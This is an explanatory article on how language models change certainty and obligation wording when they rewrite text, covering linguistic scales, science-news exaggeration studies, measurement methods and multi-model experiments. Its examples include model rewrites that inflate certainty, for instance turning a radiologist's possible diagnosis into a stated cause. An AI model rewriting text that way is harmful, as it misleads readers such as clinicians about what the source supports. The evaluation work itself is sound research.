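# How language models change hedges, certainty and obligations when they rewrite text

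## What are hedges, certainty markers and obligations, and how can a rewrite change them?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to write new text and to rework existing text, for example by paraphrasing a paragraph, summarising a report, simplifying a medical result for a patient, or polishing an essay (improving its language without checking or changing its claims). The new version may keep the information of the old one but change how certain a finding sounds, which people the finding covers, or how binding a rule is. Linguists have long studied the words that express these differences, and scholars of journalism have tracked similar changes in science news. Research on language models draws on both, and much of it examines whether models tend to make claims firmer and rules softer, or the reverse,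 and under what conditions.

Researchers need a source text to measure this kind of change. When a model writes from scratch, they can compare its wording only with what people write in similar circumstances, and a difference there does not show how the model would change a text it was given.

### Certainty

*Epistemic* language concerns how likely or well supported a claim is. A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "possibly". A certainty marker raises it, as "clearly", "demonstrates" and "confirms" do. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study of how chatbots express confidence, call the two groups weakeners and strengtheners. One and the same finding can stand at several strengths:

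- The drug might reduce falls.
- The results suggest that the drug reduces falls.
- The results show that the drug reduces falls.
- The drug reduces falls.

A plain statement commits the writer more fully than one with a hedge or certainty marker, because it doesn't mention the evidence. A rewrite can therefore make a claim sound more certain just by deleting words.

Rankings like this one are rough, and linguists dispute parts of them. Von Fintel and Gillies (2010), in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, place "it must be raining" above "it is almost certainly raining", followed by "presumably" and then "might". The place of the plain "it is raining" is less clear. One common view is that it is stronger than "it must be raining", because people tend to say "must" when they infer something they have not seen. Von Fintel and Gillies (2021) reply that "must" does not always convey weakness. If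 a ball is in A, B or C, but not in A or B, then it must be in C, without any doubt. A paraphrase that changes "must be" to "is" therefore may or may not make the claim more certain.

Studies of health news use a finer scale. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, graded statements on seven levels. The lowest two were for texts that made no statement about a relation or denied one. Above them came "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and, at the top, "increases". The scale combines certainty with causation. Changing "might increase" to "increases" removes doubt, whereas changing "associated with" to "increases" also turns a correlation into a cause. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and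 academic press releases*, cite an earlier experiment in which readers did not consistently tell "might", "linked to" and "associated with" apart. A rewrite that swaps one of these for another may therefore not change how certain the claim seems to readers.

A sentence can also express doubt without a hedge. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". In their collection of findings from news and scientific abstracts, the number of hedges correlated only moderately (0.55) with readers' ratings of certainty. They also separated six things a sentence can be certain or uncertain about: a number, the extent of an effect, its probability, the conditions on it, the researchers' own interpretation, and what ought to happen next.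 Readers rated findings much less certain overall when the doubt was about probability or future action, while doubt about a number or an extent made little difference. This suggests that a rewrite that drops "approximately" from "approximately 250 participants" changes the reader's impression less than one that drops "possibly" from "possibly cures".

### Obligation

*Deontic* language concerns what somebody requires, recommends, permits or forbids. Obligation strength, meaning how binding a directive is, runs from "must" through "should" to "may". Ordinary speech leaves these words loose, but some institutions have fixed them. The best-known definition comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, a document known as RFC 2119, defined three levels:

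- MUST, or SHALL, marks an absolute requirement.
- SHOULD means that valid reasons to ignore the item may exist in particular circumstances, but that whoever ignores it has to understand and weigh the full implications first.
- MAY marks an item as truly optional.

SHOULD is more demanding here than in everyday advice. Replacing MUST with SHOULD allows exceptions, and replacing SHOULD with MAY removes the need to justify them. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) restricts the special meanings to words in capitals, so lowercase "must" and "should" keep their normal English senses. If a model changes "MUST" to "must", the sentence may well still be binding, but the official definition no longer covers it.

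Legislators in the European Union write "shall" where most English speakers would write "must". In the EU's law on artificial intelligence, "shall" expresses obligations, "shall not" prohibitions, and "may" or "is empowered to" permissions (Lawniczak, 2025, *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*). The European Commission's *English Style Guide* (2023) advises anyone paraphrasing a legal provision to replace "shall" with "must", "has to" or "is required to". These replacements keep the obligation, whereas "should" would remove it. Toumi, Aballéa and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of How the Term "Shall" Is Understood and Applied*, examined an EU regulation on health technology assessment that contains "shall" 209 times, "should" 87 times and "may" 19 times. They explain that "should" belongs in recitals (the statements of reasons before the articles) and in guidance, where it expresses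 a preference and creates no legal duty.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since July 2026, rewrote part of the AI Act's Article 11 on technical documentation. Smaller companies "may" now supply the documentation in a simplified manner, but those that do "shall use" an official form. The summary "smaller companies should use the simplified form" would turn both the permission and the duty into advice. A rewrite can also change an obligation while keeping the modal verb. Under the amended Article 4, companies that provide or deploy AI systems "shall take measures" to support their staff's AI literacy, but under the next sentence the companies need not guarantee any specific level of it. A summary that kept "shall" and dropped that next sentence would make the duty seem stricter than it is.

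Outside law and technical standards, "should" is the least stable of the three words. *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation*, a review of British guidelines on antibiotics for cattle and sheep, describes "must" as the least variable term and "should" as an intermediate level that leaves vets room to decide and is likely to be read in more varied ways. Obligation words also differ in tone. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, point out that "you have to" often presents an obligation as the result of practical constraints, while "must" in writing tends to sound formal or institutional. A model that replaces one with the other may keep the rule's strength but change the relationship between writer and reader.

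### Words that serve both scales

"Must" expresses necessity, which can come from what the speaker knows or from a rule. In "she must be home", the speaker draws a conclusion from evidence, such as a light in the window, while "she must pay" states a duty. "Have to" is at least as flexible. The encyclopedia article *Modality and Language* gives the examples "It has to be raining" (an inference from wet umbrellas), "Visitors have to leave by six p.m." (a hospital rule) and "I have to sneeze" (a physical need).

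"May" is both a common hedge and the ordinary word for permission. "The drug may cause dizziness" hedges a claim, and "patients may take the drug with food" gives permission. The European Commission warns drafters against using "may not" for prohibitions, since readers could take it to express a possibility. A model could make the same mistake and turn "visitors may not enter" into "visitors might not enter", which changes a ban into a statement about what might happen. The ambiguity also makes it harder to detect such shifts by counting words, because fewer uses of "may" could mean fewer hedges, fewer permissions, or both.

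### One invented passage and five changes

The following passage is an invention, and so are its drug and its trial.

> In a 12-week trial of 240 adults over 65 with high blood pressure, the drug lowered blood pressure and may have reduced falls. Clinics must test kidney function before prescribing the drug and should repeat the test after three months.

It contains a firm finding, a hedged finding, a study population, a binding rule and a recommendation. A rewrite can change each one separately.

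| Change | Original wording | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge deleted | the drug … may have reduced falls | the drug … reduced falls |
| Hedge added | the drug lowered blood pressure | the drug appeared to lower blood pressure |
| Scope widened | In a 12-week trial of 240 adults over 65 with high blood pressure, the drug lowered blood pressure | The drug lowers blood pressure |
| Obligation weakened | Clinics must test kidney function | Clinics should test kidney function |
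| Obligation strengthened | should repeat the test after three months | must repeat the test after three months |

Deleting the hedge makes the rewrite sound more certain than its source, which is called certainty inflation. Adding a hedge has the opposite effect, called certainty deflation. The added "appeared to" is also an ungrounded qualification, because the passage gives no reason to doubt the blood-pressure result.

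Scope means the people, conditions and times to which a claim applies. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, so it applies well beyond the 240 older adults studied over twelve weeks. Changing "lowered" to "lowers" helps broaden the claim, because the past tense reports what happened in one trial, while the present tense describes what the drug does in general. The rewrite removed no hedge, so a check for hedges alone would miss the change.

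A rewrite can make several changes at once and still read well: "The drug lowers blood pressure and reduces falls. Clinics should test kidney function before prescribing it and repeat the test after three months." Both instructions now use "should", which turns the duty into a recommendation. If both used "must", the recommendation would become a duty instead.

All the facts in that short version, including the drug, the falls, the clinics and the kidney test, come from the original, and no sentence contradicts it. A hedge marks how well supported a claim is, such as "the drug reduced falls". Likewise, "must" and "should" mark how free a clinic is to skip an action, such as testing kidney function. These words usually add no facts of their own, so a rewriter can change them while keeping the claim or action the same. A rewriter can also widen a claim's scope by leaving out the study population,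 and a reader who checks the remaining details one by one will find nothing wrong.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expressed certainty from factuality, which is whether a claim is true. If the invented drug really does prevent falls, "The drug reduced falls" is true but still claims more than the trial supported. Calibration is a third property, which is how closely the certainty expressed in claims matches how often they prove true. One of the paper's examples comes from a real chest X-ray report. The radiologist offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as a possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. When the language model Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased the sentence, it stated that the disease was the cause. The paraphrase kept both the finding and the diagnosis, but a clinician who relied on it could start treating a disease that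 the radiologist had only raised as a possibility.

### Science news before language models

People were strengthening scientific claims long before software could do it. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases that leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. Of the press releases they could assess on each point, 40% gave more direct advice than the article, 33% made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, and 36% drew inflated conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations. Journalists often passed these changes on. When a press release inflated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

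Bratton and colleagues repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015 and found exaggeration rates of 27% for causal claims, 21% for conclusions about humans and 51% for advice. The advice figure is the least reliable because the coding counted any advice that was not in the journal article as exaggeration, even a press officer's added warning against eating too much chocolate.

The rate of overstatement also changes over time. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) counted only "can cause" and outright causal claims as overstatements. They found them in 28% of press releases from the first half of 2014 and in 13% a year later, after the original study had attracted wide publicity. The publicity may have helped, but a similar definition had given 19% for 2011, so the 2014 rate may simply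 have been unusually high.

Pei and Jurgens, by contrast, matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with their descriptions in American news and found that the news versions sounded less certain on average. This result and the inflation that Sumner's group found can both hold, because the studies measured different things. Sumner's group graded the main causal claim of correlational health studies, whereas Pei and Jurgens used a trained model to score the overall certainty of findings from many fields. For example, a journalist can change "associated with" to "causes" and still add that researchers only suspect it.

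Belem and colleagues, citing earlier work on press releases, news and social media, report that people inflate around 30% of findings. This figure is only a rough comparison for the experiments on language models, because press officers and journalists write for a new audience and choose what to emphasise, while a model asked for a paraphrase has not been asked to do either.

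## How do researchers measure a change in certainty or obligation?

In the press-release studies, people read and graded each statement. Studies of language models cover much more text. Belem and colleagues, for example, collected nearly 12,000 single-sentence rewrites from five models. Researchers therefore automate most of the comparison, and their choice of method affects how much change they find and sometimes its direction.

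### Counting words from a list

The simplest method is to count hedges, certainty markers or obligation words in two sets of texts and compare the rates. Its main advantage is that anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer. Hart and colleagues counted seven obligation forms: "must", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to", "had to" and "should". Their program converted each text to lowercase, searched for whole words and reported the number per 10,000 words. They found fewer obligation words in texts that models wrote from scratch than in human texts.

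Hart and colleagues list "must be a witch", from a human-written story, among the forms that express obligation, although the phrase expresses an inference. They acknowledge that their counts do not separate the two uses, and they treat the figures as a measure of which modal words writers use. If people and models use "must" for inferences at different rates, part of the apparent gap in obligation would come from that difference.

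The result also depends on which words are on the list. "Shall" is not, so a paraphrase that changed "shall" to "must", as the European Commission advises, would count as adding an obligation, although the duty is the same. Changing "must" to "is required to" would count as losing one. Lowercasing the text also erases the difference between "MUST" and "must" in internet standards.

Counting hedges from a list can also miss a change in certainty. Belem and colleagues report a chain of repeated paraphrases in which an opacity on a chest X-ray first "could represent an early pneumonia". In the next version, infiltrates "are suggested by" the image, and in a later one, infiltration "is evidenced by" it. The first change replaces one hedge with another, so the count stays the same even though the claim gets firmer.

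Counting hedges also treats them all as equally informative. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, separates markers that tie a claim to some evidence from "performed hesitancy", wording that sounds uncertain without specifying what is uncertain. When models and people wrote argumentative essays from scratch, performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in the models' essays. A plain hedge count could therefore make those essays look more careful than they are.

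### Scoring each text alone with a trained classifier

A classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled, so it can pick up cues that no list contains. In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) labelled 949 sentences from life-science papers as uncertain, neutral or certain, then tested five measures against those labels. Two neural networks trained on certainty ratings, one built by Pei and Jurgens, matched the labels significantly better than a count based on 540 hedges. They also beat GPT-4, which Shao and Sourati asked to score each sentence from 1 to 100. That test dates from September 2023, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

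Researchers measure a change by scoring the source and the rewrite separately and subtracting. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired 800 findings from papers with versions from news stories and tweets, and had people rate the certainty of each text on its own, using a four-point scale. The certainty label changed in 60% of the pairs. However, the raters' agreement (Cohen's κ) was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Raters who agree this little can easily give two equally certain sentences different labels, so some of the 60% is probably noise.

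Two other figures support that reading. When Wührl and colleagues merged the middle grades with the ends of the scale, only 15% of the certain findings became uncertain and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain. Belem and colleagues compared papers side by side with human-written news from the same collection and detected a change in 23.9% of pairs. The two teams selected their pairs differently, and only Wührl and colleagues included tweets, so the method does not account for the whole difference. Classifiers trained on noisy labels are also still imprecise. The best certainty classifier that Wührl and colleagues built reached an F1 score of 0.56, where 1 would mean every label was correct.

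Belem and colleagues asked two language models to make small edits to 400 scientific findings so that each sounded more certain, less certain or about the same. They then scored the edited findings with Pei and Jurgens's classifiers and their own reconstruction of Wührl and colleagues' classifier. The scores fell clearly when the edits lowered certainty, but barely moved when the edits raised it. One classifier gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of the liver in a disease, so the score had almost no room to rise for the stronger version, "strongly support" (0.999). A study that relies on such scores may therefore miss increases in certainty whenever the source already sounds fairly sure. The test does not directly undermine Pei and Jurgens's finding that news sounds less certain than abstracts, because that finding relied on their overall certainty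 score and the test used their classifiers for separate aspects of certainty.

Using a newer language model did not solve the problem. Belem and colleagues asked gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, to score the certainty of sentences from 0 to 1, and it often gave the original and the edited sentence the same score. They concluded that a text scored alone lacks a reference point.

### Comparing source and rewrite with an LLM judge

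Belem and colleagues therefore had a model compare the two texts directly. Their definition starts with c(x), the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source text x₀ and a model's rewrite x₁, the certainty difference is:

> δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than its source (certainty inflation), a negative δ means that it sounds less certain (certainty deflation), and zero means that the certainty did not change. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, so it is the sum of an upward rate (δ > 0) and a downward rate (δ < 0). If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their sources and 20 sound less certain, the upward rate is 30%, the downward rate is 20% and the distortion rate is 50%. The average δ of the same rewrites could be close to zero, because increases and decreases can cancel out.

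Researchers can't measure c(x) directly from a text, so the judge estimates only the direction and rough size of δ. Belem and colleagues show the judge, gpt-5.4-mini, both texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without revealing which is the source. The model reasons about the certainty of each, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Because LLM judges can favour a text for its position, the researchers ask again with the order reversed. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the researchers use the weaker one. If the answers conflict, they count the pair as a tie.

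Such conflicts affected 7% to 13% of the paraphrases of scientific findings and 10% to 18% of the rewrites in newspaper style, depending on the model that wrote them. Belem and colleagues passed the conflicting cases to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which labeled about half of them ties and could not resolve another third.

On the edited findings, an early version of the judge, which chose between three answers, detected 99 of 100 reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. It also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, nine upward and four downward. Some of these shifts may be real, since the three researchers who checked a sample of such pairs by hand agreed poorly about them (κ of about 0.22). But if the judge reports a distortion rate in the low teens, most of those distortions could be false alarms.

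In the main validation, Belem and colleagues compared the judge with 129 American adults with university degrees, using 240 pairs of sources and rewrites. They had excluded nine other people for failed attention checks or similar problems. Each person judged 20 pairs on the same five-point scale, giving about eleven judgements per pair. Agreement between people (Krippendorff's α) was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then correlated each person's answers with the average answer of the others. The mean correlation was 0.34 for an individual annotator and 0.47 for the judge. The judge beat the best trained classifier by 0.16.

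The judge is a better guide to the typical reader than one randomly chosen reader is, but that is a modest standard when readers agree so little. Training can raise agreement. Pei and Jurgens's annotators reached an α of 0.67 for single sentences after an hour of instruction and several rounds of discussion. Ordinary readers don't get this training, and for them many rewrites have no single correct change in certainty.

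When an effect is small, one verdict on one pair is weak evidence. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces random error and can reveal a strong tendency in one direction. But it doesn't remove bias in the judge, such as a slight preference for the way models phrase things, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that bias either. The judge's bias could explain a gap of two or three points between a model's upward and downward rates, but it is much less likely to explain a gap of 20 points.

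The distortion rate also depends on how large a shift must be to count, because it weights slight and drastic shifts equally. For newspaper-style rewrites, the rate ranged from 44% to 75% across models when every shift counted, and from 4% to 16% when only the two "clearly" answers counted. The direction of the shifts was more robust than the rate, since four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it under the stricter rule.

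For whole documents, the judge first matches each claim in the source with its counterpart in the rewrite. Belem and colleagues checked this version on 160 constructed medical pairs, but they also used those pairs to refine the prompt and had no independent human ratings of them, so their results for documents are less reliable than those for sentences. For both sentences and documents, the judge compares only how confidently the two texts express a claim. It doesn't record whether the source supports an added doubt, or whether the claim now covers more people.

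### Tracking what happens to each claim

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models add doubts or withdraw conclusions when they revise research papers, which required a more detailed record. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the coding without being told who had written each text.

The first measure concerns what a rewrite adds. The coder checks each sentence against the material that the writer had, and marks three kinds of ungrounded qualification: statements that the results do not show something, doubts or limitations that the source does not raise, and vague restrictions such as "in the evaluated settings". The rate is:

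> R = 100 × (sentences with an ungrounded qualification) ÷ (total number of words)

One such sentence in a paragraph of 128 words, the average length of the originals, gives a rate of 0.78 per 100 words. A sentence with three added doubts counts only once. The rate can fall even when the number of qualifications rises, if the paragraph grows faster. This happened when models revised the same paragraph several times.

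For the second measure, the coder lists every claim in the original paragraph and gives each one a status. The invented examples below start from the claim "The drug reduces falls".

| Status | Possible wording in the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Kept | The drug lowers the number of falls |
| Strengthened | The drug clearly reduces falls |
| Weakened | The drug may reduce falls |
| Scoped | In this trial, the drug reduced falls |
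| Retracted | The trial does not establish that the drug reduces falls |
| Dropped | The claim no longer appears |

The softening rate is the share of all original claims that the rewrite weakens or narrows, and the retraction rate is the share that it retracts.

To validate the first measure, Liao and colleagues had another model write sentences of known types and inserted them into the original paragraphs. The coder recognised 97% of the planted qualifications (300 of 308) and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations. The planted sentences were probably easier to classify than natural ones, because the model wrote them to fit the categories. When a second coder, Qwen3-32B, labelled the real rewrites, the two agreed on 97% of sentences, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.66. Chance agreement was high because most sentences contain no qualification.

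The retraction rate is less reliable. On a sample of 762 claims, two other models' agreement with the main coder on retractions was κ = 0.35 and 0.71, and each found 17 retractions where the main coder had found 11. Most disagreements were about whether a claim was weakened or retracted. Two doctoral students later checked 58 claims, 46 of which the coder had marked as retracted. Both called the change a retraction in only 18 cases, and at least one did in 28. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model withdraws a claim.

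If a model is given one paragraph and adds a doubt that the rest of the paper would justify, the coder still counts that doubt as "ungrounded". Liao and colleagues tried using an LLM judge to decide which original claims were overstated, based on a summary of each paper's evidence. Two other students agreed with the judge on 9 of the 12 claims it had labelled as supported, but on none of the 12 it had labelled as overstated or contradicted. The researchers dropped the judge and had people read the full papers instead.

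These tools measure how firmly a text makes a claim, so researchers would need to validate them again before using them on rules. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that language models overwhelmingly classified sentences with "must" or "have to" as obligations, even in a set of everyday sentences that expressed no obligation. An LLM judge of obligation strength could therefore make the same error as the word list and count "must be a witch" as a duty.

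## Do models make findings sound more certain when they rewrite them?

Most of the models that researchers have tested make findings sound more certain when they rewrite them, but how often they do so depends on the model, the kind of text and the instructions. The broadest evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who tested models on scientific findings and chest X-ray reports between March and May 2026.

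### Single sentences

The scientific collection contained 397 single-sentence findings from fields including biology, psychology and computer science. The medical collection contained 800 sentences from X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. Belem and colleagues drew half of these from sentences that a trained classifier had labelled uncertain and half from sentences it had labelled certain. Real reports consist mostly of plain descriptions, so this sample has far more hedges than a typical report.

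Five models rewrote every sentence: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-nano, Llama 3.3 (70B) and Qwen3 (8B). The first three are the small, cheap versions in their families. Each model had four tasks:

- **Scientific paraphrase:** restate the finding in one sentence and avoid copying its phrases.
- **News:** rewrite the finding in one sentence, as a *New York Times* journalist would.
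- **Radiology paraphrase:** restate the sentence.
- **Radiology simplification:** use clearer language, keep all the clinical information and add no interpretation.

The LLM judge then compared each rewrite with its source. The table gives the distortion rates (upward and downward shifts together) in per cent.

| Model | Scientific paraphrase | News | Radiology paraphrase | Radiology simplification |
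|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The judge's false alarms could account for most of the lowest figures, such as GPT-5.4-nano's 12.5%, but not for rates of 40% or more.

The prompts may also explain part of the gap between science and radiology. Only the scientific paraphrase prompt told models not to copy phrases. A model that follows that instruction has to replace "may be" or "suggests", often with wording that is stronger or weaker. The radiology prompts let models keep the radiologist's hedge.

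Rewriting as news raised the rate for every model, by 27 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 5 for Llama. Much of the difference came from the opening words. In one source, studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 began with "Scientists have discovered" and Gemini with "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence that". In another news rewrite, Gemini removed doubt and also replaced a correlation with a cause. The source reported that a property of cell channels correlated with their activation, and Gemini wrote that the property "directly dictates" how the channels open and close.

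Some changes are harder to notice. In one source, three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements to breach an industry code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as violating it. "Identified" implies that the advertisements did violate the code, which "perceived" leaves open.

GPT-5.4-nano had the lowest rate for news, at 44.3%, but this was still almost twice the 23.9% that the judge found in human-written news. However, the journalists had not been asked to restate single sentences.

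### Upward and downward shifts

Belem and colleagues divided the rate of upward changes by the rate of downward changes, so a ratio of 2 means that upward changes were twice as common.

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2.0 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and radiology. On science, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often (ratios of 0.9 and 1.0). On radiology, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it (0.6), but GPT-5.4-nano's paraphrases raised it in 20.8% of sentences and lowered it in 5.0%.

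To check whether these results depended on the judge, Belem and colleagues scored the same rewrites with their reconstruction of Wührl and colleagues' certainty classifier. The distortion rates fell, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and Qwen3 still inflated certainty in scientific paraphrases two to three times as often as they deflated it. GPT-5.4-nano stayed close to balanced, but Llama did not. By the classifier's scores, Llama raised certainty in 21.7% of scientific paraphrases and lowered it in 11.6%. In radiology paraphrases, the figures were 11.8% and 1.2%. The judge agrees better with human readers than the classifier does, so its scores for Llama deserve more weight, but the evidence that Llama is an exception is still much weaker than the evidence for GPT-5.4-nano.

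Shortening is another possible explanation, because a shorter sentence has less room for hedges. Shorter rewrites did inflate certainty more often. But among news rewrites within one word of their source's length, about 45% to 55% of the outputs from several models still sounded more certain, so those models must have replaced weaker words with stronger ones.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Rewriting can hardly make an already certain sentence more certain or a heavily hedged one less certain. If a collection contains many hedged sentences, a model could therefore raise certainty more often than it lowers it, even with no general bias toward confident wording.

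Belem and colleagues dealt with this by ranking the source sentences from least to most certain. The judge model compared many pairs of sources, and a statistical model then turned the results into a strength score λ for each sentence, much as chess ratings turn the results of games into a score for each player. The probability that the judge finds sentence *i* more certain than sentence *j* is:

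> P(*i* more certain than *j*) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + θ√(λᵢλⱼ))

The parameter θ is at least 1 and controls how common ties are. If two sentences have the same score and θ is 2, each wins a third of the comparisons and the rest are ties. A plain report of changed gene expression in a tumour scored 6.26, while a finding that models "suggest" opossum expansion "may" benefit from farmland scored 0.0014.

The researchers then compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. If certainty shifted only because hedged text has more room to rise and confident text has more room to fall, models would raise certainty in the hedged group about as often as they lowered it in the confident group. In the science findings, every model except Llama raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the hedged group but lowered it in only 10% to 35% of the confident group. In the radiology sentences,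 the same models raised certainty in 25% to 30% of the hedged group and lowered it in fewer than 16% of the confident group. Llama lowered certainty in the confident group at least as often as it raised it in the hedged group.

This is good evidence of a real preference, though sentences in one group may have more room to change than those in the other, even when the groups are the same size. Among the radiology sentences that Belem and colleagues print as examples, those near the middle of the ranking score around 1. The most certain scores 8, while the most hedged scores 0.00015, thousands of times lower than the middle. A model that moved every sentence towards average certainty would therefore change the hedged ones more, and the judge would detect those larger changes more easily.

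Such averaging cannot fully explain the added certainty, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini also raised the certainty of about 20% of the scientific findings that were already confident. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in a finding about the lasting effects of a single meal.

### Larger models

The models in the main experiment might exaggerate because they are small. Belem and colleagues tested this with five more models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The table gives the upward and downward rates in per cent. The "down" figures are the distortion rate minus the upward rate.

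| Model | News, up | News, down | Radiology, up | Radiology, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
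| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Belem and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to distort certainty less, but that the effect is inconsistent. How size affects strengthening and weakening differs by model family. In news, the larger Claude models strengthened findings less often than the smaller ones but weakened them about as often. Gemini 3.5 Flash strengthened findings as often as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and its distortion rate was lower only because it weakened fewer. Its ratio of strengthened to weakened findings was therefore higher, at 2.5 compared with 1.8. GPT-5.4, by contrast, weakened findings in news about twice as often as it strengthened them.

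In radiology, larger models were not consistently better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the eight models to lower certainty more often than it raised it, while the larger Claude Opus 4.7 raised it more often. The models differ in age as well as size. The Claude models are versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and the Gemini models are versions 3.1 and 3.5, so changes in training could explain the differences.

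GPT-5.4-mini was also the judge, and it might favour its own style. The researchers got the same ranking of the GPT models when they used the trained classifier instead, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the low GPT rates.

### Whole documents

People ask models to rework abstracts or reports more often than single sentences. Belem and colleagues collected 500 abstracts, 100 from each of five fields in the life and social sciences. The abstracts were published in 2020, so people almost certainly wrote them. The models either rephrased each abstract at about the same length or summarised its main finding in one sentence. The researchers also had the models paraphrase or simplify 800 complete findings sections from X-ray reports, each with at least one hedged sentence.

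In the abstracts, the judge found a change in certainty in 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims, and most of the changes were increases. Increases were 3.1 times as common as decreases for GPT-5.4-nano, 6.3 times for Qwen3, 10.8 times for Gemini and 11.3 times for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper lists a ratio of 12.3 for Llama, but that appears to be an error, because Llama changed 15.8% of claims and made 12.3% more certain, which gives a ratio of about 3.5. Even so, both models that raised and lowered certainty about equally often in single findings clearly inflated it in abstracts.

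These ratios should be read with caution. The constructed pairs that the researchers used to check the whole-document judge came only from radiology, and they ran no comparable test on the version for abstracts, which produced the study's most lopsided results. The ratios also combine rephrasings with one-sentence summaries, so they do not separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of a one-sentence limit.

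In the complete X-ray reports, the judge found a change in only 2.0% to 5.0% of sentences. Part of the drop from the single-sentence results must be due to the sample, since half of the single sentences came from the uncertain group, while a whole report contains many plain sentences such as "The right lung is clear". The ratios ranged from 0.9 for Llama to 4.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A low rate per sentence can still matter in medicine, because a report's few hedged sentences are often about a possible diagnosis.

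### From a possible diagnosis to a stated one

In the X-ray report where Qwen3 turned a possible lung disease into a stated cause, the radiologist could see the enlarged space behind the breastbone but not what had caused it, and the disease was only one of several possible diagnoses. The paraphrase made the explanation sound as certain as the observation. A clinician who reads only the paraphrase cannot tell that the radiologist left the cause open, and so has less reason to order a test that could distinguish between the diagnoses.

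Other shifts are smaller. One simplification changed a lung opacity "concerning for pneumonia" to one "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". One paraphrase changed a heart outline that "appears top normal in size" to "The heart is a normal size", which drops the hedge and no longer tells the reader that the size was at the upper limit of normal.

Some of the judge's verdicts are questionable, however. One radiologist warned that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". A model rewrote this as a statement that it was difficult to determine whether there was fluid. The judge called the rewrite clearly more certain, though many readers would see little difference.

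### Repeated paraphrases

Text is often rewritten more than once, for example when somebody summarises a summary. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for five rounds in total. They compared every version with the original, not with the version before it.

For scientific findings, the rates at which models raised and lowered certainty both jumped in the first round of paraphrasing and then levelled off. In radiology, the upward rate kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, and across models the upward rate was 13 to 20 percentage points higher in the fifth round than in the first. The downward rate barely changed, and it stayed below 15% for every model except Llama.

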